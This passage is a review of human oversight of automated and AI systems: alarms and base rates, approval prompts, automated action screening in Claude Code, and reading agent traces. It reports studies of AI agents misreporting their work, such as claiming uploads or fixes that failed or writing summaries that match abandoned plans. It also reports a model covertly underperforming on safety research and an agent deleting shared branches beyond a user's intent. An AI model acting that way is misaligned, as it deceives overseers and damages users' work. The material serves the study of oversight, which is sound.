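The other two formats, a direct answer and a chain chosen by majority vote among several attempts, fell in between on locating errors. People most often named the version split into smaller problems as the best for locating errors, but it was one of the worst and produced the most false alarms.

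Plain steps may work well because a reader can check each one against the one before, whereas a plan has to be compared with its execution. But the study is small, and each person searched for errors in only one problem. The researchers planted errors in factual problems for only two of the formats, so the percentages do not all come from the same tasks. A planted arithmetic error may also be easier to find than a mistake that a model makes on its own and presents with a fluent argument.

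*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people flawed reasoning from a model and found that those who missed the error reported more agreement and trust than those who noticed it. This is a correlation, so trusting readers may have looked less carefully, or readers who found nothing wrong may have become more trusting.

### Explanations that do not reflect the model

A person can check every step of an explanation and still not know how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents that process. Lim and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that a language model's written reasoning can misrepresent the factors that determined its answer. A coding agent's summary of its own work could have the same fault.

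Heat maps and feature weights can be unfaithful too, because methods such as LIME only approximate a complex model. One test is to replace some of the model's learned weights with random ones and redraw the map. If the map barely changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned. Some methods fail this test, but the maps in Chapagai and colleagues' study passed.

A map can pass the test without being useful for catching errors. Chapagai and colleagues show that for one common type of network, a standard heat map is just the model's score for a disease, spread out over the image. The map is faithful but gives no independent evidence about whether the score is right, so a radiologist who takes it as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice.

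Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning matters less than whether it helps the person verify the answer. If a highlighted path leads out of a maze, the person can check it, and it doesn't matter whether the AI found the exit that way. The weights of a very large model would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could use them to check an answer quickly.

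That seems right for mazes, but operators also use explanations to learn what to expect from the system in later cases. If a maintenance system's written explanation cites vibration readings that the system ignores, the engineer may trust it with the next vibration fault.

Sometimes the problem is how a system decides. Suppose a bank's software rejects an applicant and gives low income as the reason. The loan officer checks and finds that the income is low. But the software may have rejected the applicant because of their postcode, and nothing on the screen would show this. An auditor could find out by changing only the postcode and running the application again.

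## Alarms and requests for approval

An alarm or a request for approval interrupts an operator's other work and calls for a judgement, often within seconds. If most interruptions need no action, operators learn to dismiss them.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose software checks a pump 100,000 times, and the pump has a fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The software has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%:

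| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, about 4.5%. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The base rate is how often faults occur, here 0.001. The software is very good at telling faults from normal operation, with a d' of about 3.7. Most of its alarms are still false, because there are 999 normal checks for every faulty one, and 2% of those set off an alarm, which makes about 20 false alarms.

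Catching every fault would raise the share of real alarms only to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 32%, but that requires better sensors or software. If the designer only raised the alarm's cut-off until half of the alarms were real, the software would miss about 31% of faults instead of 5%, which few designers would accept for a fault that could destroy the pump.

On an old pump with a fault in 1 of every 50 checks, a much larger share of the same software's alarms, 49%, would be real. If a supplier tests an alarm on recordings that contain many faults, it will therefore look far more trustworthy than it will be in use.

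### Acting on alarms and relaxing between them

The absence of an alarm can be useful information even when the alarms themselves are unreliable. In the table, only 5 of the 97,907 checks that raised no alarm missed a fault, or about 1 in 20,000. An operator could reasonably doubt every alarm from this software and still leave the pump alone when there is no alarm.

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means relaxing when the alarm is silent. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one. The distinction had appeared earlier as a tentative finding in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an experiment in which people did not make the best use of a warning system's information, whether or not the warnings were valid. Drnec,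 Marathe and colleagues, in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016), point out that people can do too much of either. They may act on every alarm without confirming it, or stop looking at the process.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that people don't keep compliance and reliance fully separate. Ideally, false alarms would reduce only compliance and missed faults would reduce only reliance. In the experiment, 32 students held a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which showed a failure in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

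The students with many false alarms were the worst at detecting failures, with a d' of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for those whose alarm missed failures and 3.03 for those with no alarm. They also tracked the target less well than students with the perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent. They were apparently still checking the gauge, although silence from their alarm always meant that nothing had failed. Missed failures seemed to reduce only reliance.

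False alarms may still sometimes be preferable to misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of cockpit alerts about nearby aircraft, concluded that some extra false alarms are worth having because alerts that miss conflicts are harmful. Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group heard an alarm in 72 of 80 trials, a rate few real systems would match. Results for drivers are also mixed. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, false alarms made drivers less likely to respond to collision warnings in some simulator studies but made little difference in others. How quickly people can check an alarm probably matters. A driver can often dismiss a false warning with a glance at the road, whereas the students had to do arithmetic to read the gauge.

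### Alarm floods

During a serious fault, an operator can get too many alarms even if all of them are true. If a pump stops, the flow, pressure and temperature further along the pipe may all leave their normal ranges, and each can set off its own alarm. The operator then has to find the pump alarm among the others.

The process industries have set numerical limits for alarms. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, collects them from the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and from a guide by EEMUA, an equipment users' association. An alarm flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

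| Measure for one operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Priority of alarms | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | A much larger share of high-priority alarms |

The target of one alarm every ten minutes gives an operator time to assess the problem, act, and see the process respond. But the target is an average, so an operator who gets 72 alarms in a 12-hour shift meets it even if 60 of them arrive in a single ten-minute flood. The priority split matters because operators have to choose which alarms to deal with first during a flood, and they can't do so if half are marked urgent.

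The guidance suggests starting with "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. For example, a tank whose level hovers at its limit may set off an alarm every few seconds until an engineer adds a short delay. Fixing these alarms takes little effort and reduces the number on quiet shifts, but it may do little for floods, where the alarms come from a real disturbance. Engineers can also suppress alarms that normally follow from a known event, such as low flow after a pump stops, but this could hide a second fault with the same symptom. EEMUA has updated its guide, *Alarm Systems*, since the Safety Centre published these limits, and the fourth edition came out in 2024.

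The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows how dangerous an alarm flood can be. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, while the control system showed the valve as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists too many alarms as one of several causes. The screens also lacked an overview of the process, maintenance was inadequate, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but the valve reading would still have been false. A display comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out, like the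 one in the DURESS simulation, might have shown that the flows contradicted the reading.

### Graded alarms

An alarm with only two states gives the same signal for a borderline reading and an obvious emergency. A graded alarm has more levels, such as yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one, so people can match their response to how likely a fault is.

In 2014, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three versions of an alarm system in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Their 44 students did arithmetic for a simulated chemical plant while the system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. Each version raised 68 alerts, and for each alert the students had to decide whether to repair the container, which they could not inspect.

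| Version | Alert | Share of alerts that were real | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three states | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four states | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

With graded alarms, students made fewer unnecessary repairs but did not miss fewer faulty containers. This may be because, in the three-state version, they ignored most of the 52 yellow alerts, which included about 15 real faults, roughly as many as the red alerts did. A missed fault and a needless repair each lost two points in the experiment, so it made sense to ignore any alert that was less than 50% likely to be real. It would not make sense if a missed fault could destroy the plant. A company that adds a yellow level should therefore expect its operators to ignore yellow, and decide whether that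 is acceptable. Wiczorek and colleagues also suggest that students using four states may have treated yellow as green, in which case a two-state alarm with a higher cut-off might have worked just as well.

Graded alarms can also do harm when people can check for themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students search X-ray images of bags with help from software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The two-state alarm showed "danger" or "safe", and the graded alarm added "warning" and "possible safe". At 70% and 80%, results with the two alarms did not differ significantly. At 90%, students with the graded alarm had a d' of 1.87, lower than the 2.56 the software alone would have achieved, while those with the two-state alarm slightly exceeded the software's score. Perhaps the intermediate labels led people to overrule software that was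 better than they were. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only six students at each level of reliability. The cockpit study also found no benefit from three levels over two.

### When software should act, ask or do nothing

Unlike an alarm, which reports something that has happened, a request for approval concerns something software is about to do, so the designer has to decide which actions are worth asking about. Horvitz, who developed the scheduling program LookOut, derived a rule for this in 1999.

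Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the software acts and whether the user wanted it to. The rule uses only two differences between these values. The loss from wrong action is how much worse it is to act than to do nothing when the user doesn't want the action. The loss from wrong inaction is how much worse it is to do nothing than to act when the user does want it.

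- If the software acts, the expected loss is (1 − p) × cost of wrong action.
- If it does nothing, the expected loss is p × cost of wrong inaction.

The two are equal at a threshold, p*:

p* = cost of wrong action / (cost of wrong action + cost of wrong inaction)

The software should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above p*. Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a folder that looks obsolete. Restoring the folder takes 30 minutes if the developer still needs it, and deleting it by hand takes 2 minutes if the agent leaves it but the developer wanted it gone. The threshold p* is then 30/32, or about 94%.

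The agent can also ask. If reading and answering a prompt takes 15 seconds and the developer always answers correctly, asking takes 0.25 minutes whatever the answer. Asking is better than doing nothing when p × 2 is more than 0.25, or p is above 12.5%. It is better than acting when (1 − p) × 30 is more than 0.25, or p is below about 99.2%. There are now two thresholds instead of one, and the agent should ask when p is between them.

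How wide that range is depends heavily on how hard the action is to undo:

| Action | Cost if unwanted | Ask when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| Move files to a recycle bin | 30 seconds | 12.5% and 50% |
| Delete a folder | 30 minutes | 12.5% and 99.2% |
| Delete a shared database | 50 hours | 12.5% and 99.99% |

The harm from a wrong decision also changes with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the software does nothing, which lowers the threshold. LookOut also let users set both thresholds directly, without estimating these harms.

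For software agents, the rule has two weak points. The agent has to estimate p, and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may be very confident that the user wants something they don't. The rule as worked out here also assumes that the person who answers the prompt reads it.

### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users rejected 3% of these permission prompts, compared with 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented.

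A 97% approval rate could mean that people aren't reading the requests, or that they are reading carefully and 97% of the commands were fine. The difference in approval rates between plans and permissions also has more than one possible explanation. A plan is easier to judge because it is about what the user wants, but it also gives the user more to disagree with, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes.

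To find out whether people notice a bad command, someone has to plant one. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, a language model that reviews actions before the agent takes them. Working back from the published totals gives the full comparison:

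| | Automated check stopped it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers also got worse as they went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the check allowed, so they added almost nothing to it.

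The rate for working programmers may well differ from 13.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that people could safely do without prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so any who assumed the test environment was disposable may have seen no harm in a command that would wipe it. The decline over the session could partly reflect differences between testers who had seen many prompts and those who had seen few. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so their d' is unknown.

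Higher stakes would probably make people more careful, but the effect would have to be very large to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so subtler ones might be even harder to catch.

Figures from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a language model graded the harm.

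Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. About half of those working from the command line had written standing rules to allow certain commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. If a company relies on prompts for safety, its busiest programmers may therefore not see any.

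These results also change what Horvitz's rule recommends. If the developer in the 30-minute folder example stops only 13.6% of unwanted deletions and approves all the wanted ones, asking takes 15 seconds and still leaves 86.4% of the loss from acting without permission. Asking is then the best choice only when p is between about 93.7% and 93.9%, instead of between 12.5% and 99.2%, because the prompt prevents few unwanted deletions but still takes up the developer's time. The agent should leave the folder alone below that range and delete it above.

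### Fewer prompts, and approval of plans

Showing fewer prompts is the simplest remedy, and some evidence from hospitals supports it. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 care providers worked with default alarm limits and 15 with limits adjusted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them, but this does not necessarily mean that they caught more emergencies. Readings between the old limit and the new one no longer set off an alarm, so someone has to be sure that they don't matter for that patient.

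Showing users fewer prompts may not be enough for them to catch a software agent's dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. A rule that allows a whole class of commands also allows the rare harmful one, without giving the user a chance to stop it.

When people are asked to approve a plan, they are still thinking about the task. One decision can replace dozens of prompts, and it concerns something the user knows about. But a plan can't include what the agent has yet to discover. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account of the automated check, describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning unused versions of some code. The agent built a list and tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their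 own computer. The user could have approved a plan to "delete old branches" without noticing this ambiguity.

The agent could ask again whenever it departs from the plan, but then software has to decide what counts as a departure. A more specific prompt, such as "Delete 14 branches, 9 of them on the shared server", might also help, because the user could compare it with what they meant. Anthropic did not test whether such prompts lead people to stop more bad commands.

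### Sorting actions by how easily people can undo them

Horvitz's thresholds imply that an agent should rarely ask about actions that are easy to undo. Anthropic's system follows this approach by letting the agent read and search files without asking, since that changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder, where version control keeps earlier copies. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the automated check unless the user has a specific rule allowing them.

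This removes many prompts at little risk, but an action can only be reversed if somebody notices that it needs to be. A wrong edit that stays in a program for three months may corrupt thousands of records, and restoring the old file won't repair them.

The same command can also be harmless in one place and irreversible in another, so a fixed list of safe commands can't separate the two cases. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but if the code goes to a public store, strangers may copy it within minutes. Discarding changes to a file is safe if there is a saved copy. The result of Anthropic's check therefore depends on where an upload is going and whether there is unsaved work.

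### Automated screening, with people kept for high-stakes actions

Anthropic has gone furthest with automated screening, which in August 2026 became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. The screening has two stages because of the base-rate problem. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, a fast filter blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage reconsidered whatever the filter had blocked and reduced this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

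If 1 action in 1,000 goes too far, about 1% of blocks would be justified with the filter alone and about 17% with both stages. An operator would soon ignore an alarm that was wrong five times out of six, but a wrong block here usually does little harm, because the agent is told about it and looks for another way to do the job. The user hears about it only if the agent decides to ask, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

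The 17% miss rate is based on so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the check is arguably a step backwards. In most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history.

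The user could have answered that question immediately, since they know best what they meant. This suggests dividing the work differently, with software judging whether an action is dangerous and the person judging whether they asked for it. But the check would have to detect when consent was uncertain, and in these cases it made the wrong decision instead of asking the user.

Screening also means that users don't see most actions. When the check lets an action through, users get no prompt, and they may come to rely, in Meyer's sense, on the absence of one. Both of Anthropic's accounts advise people to review high-stakes changes themselves, such as changes to the systems a company's customers use. This reserves human attention for the decisions where it matters most, but someone has to define "high-stakes" in advance. The reviewer also has to stay alert for rare events and step in without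 up-to-date knowledge of the work, both problems that Bainbridge described.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the check is better than repeatedly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. An agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, even if the agent misreads its instructions or the user misreads a prompt, but it also can't fix problems there. Anthropic's earlier account describes a similar drawback of isolating agents from the rest of a computer, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need network access.

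A company choosing among these remedies could repeat the planted-command test on its own staff, changing only the text of the approval prompt so that nothing dangerous runs. It should also count how often staff refuse harmless commands. If a team stops 80% of the planted commands that would affect the customer database but only 10% of the others, the company has a good case for keeping the database prompts and finding another safeguard for other commands.

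## Records of what software agents did

Coding and browsing agents now take most of their actions without asking for approval, and each approval prompt shows only a single action. To find out what an agent did between prompts, a person has to read the trace, the record of its steps shown in the interface. An hour's work can produce hundreds of entries, and the agent has usually finished by the time anyone reads them.

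### What a trace contains

A trace usually combines several kinds of material:

- the plan, which lists the steps the agent intends to take
- the tool calls, which are the commands the agent sends to a browser, file system or other program, with their results
- screenshots, if the agent works on web pages
- the agent's running commentary on what it is doing and why
- a final summary of what it did and found

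A language model writes the plan, the commentary and the summary, while the software around it records the tool calls and takes the screenshots. If an email fails to send, the record of the call should contain the error, but the model can still write that it sent it. Some interfaces replace the raw calls with short descriptions, which are easier to read but can be wrong.

### What the agent reports and what it did

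*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant ordering a pizza, garlic puffs and fries through a web-browsing agent. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent errors, gives similar examples, such as an agent that uploads three files out of five and reports uploading all of them. It counts the false report as a separate error from the failure that preceded it. That makes sense, because a user who knows that two uploads failed can try them again.

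Coding agents' reports on their work often contain false or unsupported claims. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. In 162 of them (37%), the records contradicted or did not establish at least one claim. Some of the unsupported claims may still have been true.

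The researchers also sorted 339 claims from cases in which the agent admitted a problem after a user challenged it. Of these claims, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code skipped every command it was supposed to run. The agent had made the edit, so a list of edits would have matched its report, and someone had to run the program to catch the error. Resolving such a claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

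Agents' reports also leave things out. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared plans, logs and final messages in the same collection of 5,851 sessions. The final message referred to only about one action in eleven. Some omissions are reasonable, since a summary doesn't need to list every file the agent opened. The researchers also compared the last message with the log of the whole session, so actions reported only in earlier messages counted as missing.

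Their finding about plans is more worrying. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appeared, in the same order, in the plan and in the log:

repair = (share of the report found in the plan) − (share of the report found in the log)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports all three steps. All of the report matches the plan, but only two thirds of it matches the log, so the repair score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than the work. Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work across all sessions, but the further an agent departed from its plan, the higher its repair score was. The measure is crude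 because it uses only six types of action, so it can't distinguish running the right test from running the wrong one.

A second AI model could check the claims against the log, but it has to judge them accurately. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a small 2025 model's verdicts with a person's. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person had judged unsupported, so the two researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Yang and colleagues got better results with the newer GPT-6 Astra and instructions based on the common kinds of false claim. Their detector scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that reflects both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues did not test whether developers who saw the detector's warnings would catch more errors.

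Agents' reports of their own progress can also be unreliable. In one setup in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the software stopped a run if the agent left out a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs before the work was complete, while premature claims of completion ended only 1.6%. The paper concludes that an agent's report can help with diagnosis but is unsafe to rely on alone when the software can work out the state from recorded events. By that reasoning, a progress bar for uploads should count the files the server has confirmed.

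Even a complete list of tool calls might not reveal that an agent did worse work without saying so. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done this on some safety research.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, June 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers set limits before a task, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Those who did look mostly skimmed, or noticed when a run was taking unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent partway through did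 not get it back on track, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Reviewing the results was hard because the developers had not written the code. After each correction they also had to reread everything, in case the agent had changed something else. They used four shortcuts:

- They treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
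- They skimmed the code, the summary or the agent's reasons for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

Nobody can read everything, and Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations. But the first looks risky given the drift in the SWE-chat reports. If an agent abandons its plan and then writes a summary that resembles the plan, a developer who compares the two will see no reason to open the log. The second shortcut fails whenever the tests miss a requirement, as they did in the experiment with 36 programmers and a coding agent.

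One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing their answers catches errors that only one agent makes, but agents trained on similar data may well make the same mistake.

Developers checked agents' work more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of production code, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. These interviews may not represent current practice well, since they took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Developers who now leave an agent running overnight have much more to review.

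### Lists, trees and graphs

The simplest trace is a list of steps in the order they happened. It suits someone who wants to follow one part of a run closely, but it makes separate parts hard to compare. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who gave agents research tasks, some of which ran for more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. The log presumably included the number, but nothing marked it as a decision worth checking.

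Suh and colleagues' tool, Atlas, draws the run as a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with a reason for each one it ruled out. Suppose an agent studying search software drops a question because the literature does not define it clearly. A researcher who thinks this was the interesting question can see the decision and reverse it. In a list, the researcher would have to search for the entry recording that decision without knowing it existed. But if the agent writes the reasons itself, they call for the same caution as its summaries.

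A graph can also show how steps affect one another. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for agents that repair programs. It divides each step into a thought, an action and a result, and connects them with labelled lines. If a test fails and the agent draws the wrong conclusion, the line from the result to the next thought can carry the label "misinterpretation". If the agent ignores the failure, the label is "no influence". Someone investigating a failed repair can then show only the repetitions or the ignored results. But people have to add these labels by hand. In earlier research, labelling about 14,000 pairs of elements from 120 runs took months. The tool is therefore better suited to researchers studying how agents fail than to developers who need to approve a repair quickly.

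Designers also have to decide whether people will use the trace during the run or afterwards. Someone who watches live can stop a mistake before it does harm, but has to be looking at the right moment. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, an agent comparing the cost of aquarium tickets and annual passes assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching. Most participants wanted to do something else and come back later. Checking later is reasonable when an agent is comparing ticket prices, but not when it is making a payment that can't be refunded.

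### Three studies of a web agent's trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people can find errors in a trace, and whether a different layout helps. They used the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. The person and agent together got the food order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and a list of tuna appetisers wrong in five of ten. The aquarium task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes, and ten of twelve answers were wrong. The agent's most common error, made six times, was to estimate the price for a child when it could not find one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.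 Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and many checked only the final answer unless something in it looked odd.

The second study tried three shorter designs. The first was a flowchart of the main actions in order. The second explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. The third listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. For the aquarium task, an assumption might be that the family lives outside Washington, and a requirement might be to include both children. The full trace was always available. Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct.

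| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is only suggestive, because each design was tested on different tasks. The flowchart may have had the two wrong answers that were hardest to spot. The percentages in the first column come from only 23 judgements per design, so the gap between the flowchart and the requirements is six judgements. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response.

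For the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Clicking on one took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace, and half of the answers were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces. They reported the differences as Hedges' g:

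| | Original trace | New interface | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People who found an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, although the interval around that estimate includes zero. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly because they rejected two right answers with the original trace and none with the new one. Organising the trace by requirements therefore did not help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident when they missed one.

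The study had few participants, so a larger one could find a benefit or a drawback. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. They would probably check less at work, since several said they wouldn't make that much effort for everyday tasks.

### Why a reasonable-looking process persuades

Participants in the second study who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". They were often right about the process. To calculate the aquarium savings, an agent should find the ticket and pass prices on the aquarium's website, multiply by the number of people and visits, and subtract. An agent that guesses the child's price follows almost the same steps, so a flowchart of the run gives the reader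 little evidence of whether the price was a guess.

A record of an agent's steps can give users good reason to doubt its answer, for example if the agent quotes an aquarium's price for a child but never opened the aquarium's website. But a capable agent will probably choose sensible steps even when it carries one out badly, so fewer of its errors will be visible in the record. As with explanations of AI advice, people need something they can check the answer against, such as the page where the agent found the price.

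People also tended to check whatever was easiest. In the third study, most of them confirmed the arithmetic, and several checked that the screenshots matched the text. Both checks would pass even if the agent had guessed a price and then multiplied it correctly. Doing these checks may have made people more confident about the rest.

The ticks may have added to this confidence. The researchers prepared the lists by hand but followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. The reader saw the false claim both in the trace and as a tick, which looked like an independent check. A safer design would show a tick only when a recorded event or separate check supported it, and otherwise label the item "reported by the agent".

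A trace also makes it hard to notice what is missing, because it follows the path the agent took. One participant could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. Participants therefore liked seeing the assumptions, which pointed to choices the agent could have made differently. They also liked seeing what the agent had failed to find, since "child's price not found" would have been more useful than a total presented as certain.

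Removing the process altogether would not solve the problem. With the requirements design, some people felt lost and went back to the original trace more often than with the other two designs. They wanted an overview that led to the details. Some also changed their minds about what counted as correct. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough. An automatic check could not have made that decision without information about what the recipes were for.

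### Newer trace tools and their tests

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, November 2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that lets people change the course of a run from within its trace. The developers interviewed for the paper distrusted agents' summaries, so VibeTrace uses recorded actions instead. It shows each action as a symbol in a branching diagram that grows as the agent works. Larger symbols represent actions that took longer, and red symbols represent actions that failed.

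In one trial, three actions turned red while an agent was comparing two ways of building a chat application. The user opened each one and found that the first came from a temporary limit on web searches and had done no harm. The other two turned red because the agent had no tool for writing files, which explained why the report was missing.

A user can also select an earlier action and restart from there with new instructions. One participant, who disliked the style of a meal-planning website the agent had built, went back to just before building began and told the agent to ask about the design first. This kept the earlier discussion of features and avoided the full restart that a developer had described to Dhanorkar and colleagues. Going back works well for files that the software can restore, but it does not reverse actions such as sending an email.

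VibeTrace also turns such corrections into instructions for later tasks. In a test on 20 programming problems with simulated feedback, this raised the share solved from 65% to 68%, a difference of less than one problem.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) is for people who run several agents at once. It gives each agent a desk in a cartoon office and offers several views of its run, including a feed of its activity, a timeline of how it spent its time, and a console with its commands. A developer who wants to know why a job took three hours can look at the timeline without reading the feed. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) draws the runs of programming agents as graphs.

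The tests of these tools measured quite different things:

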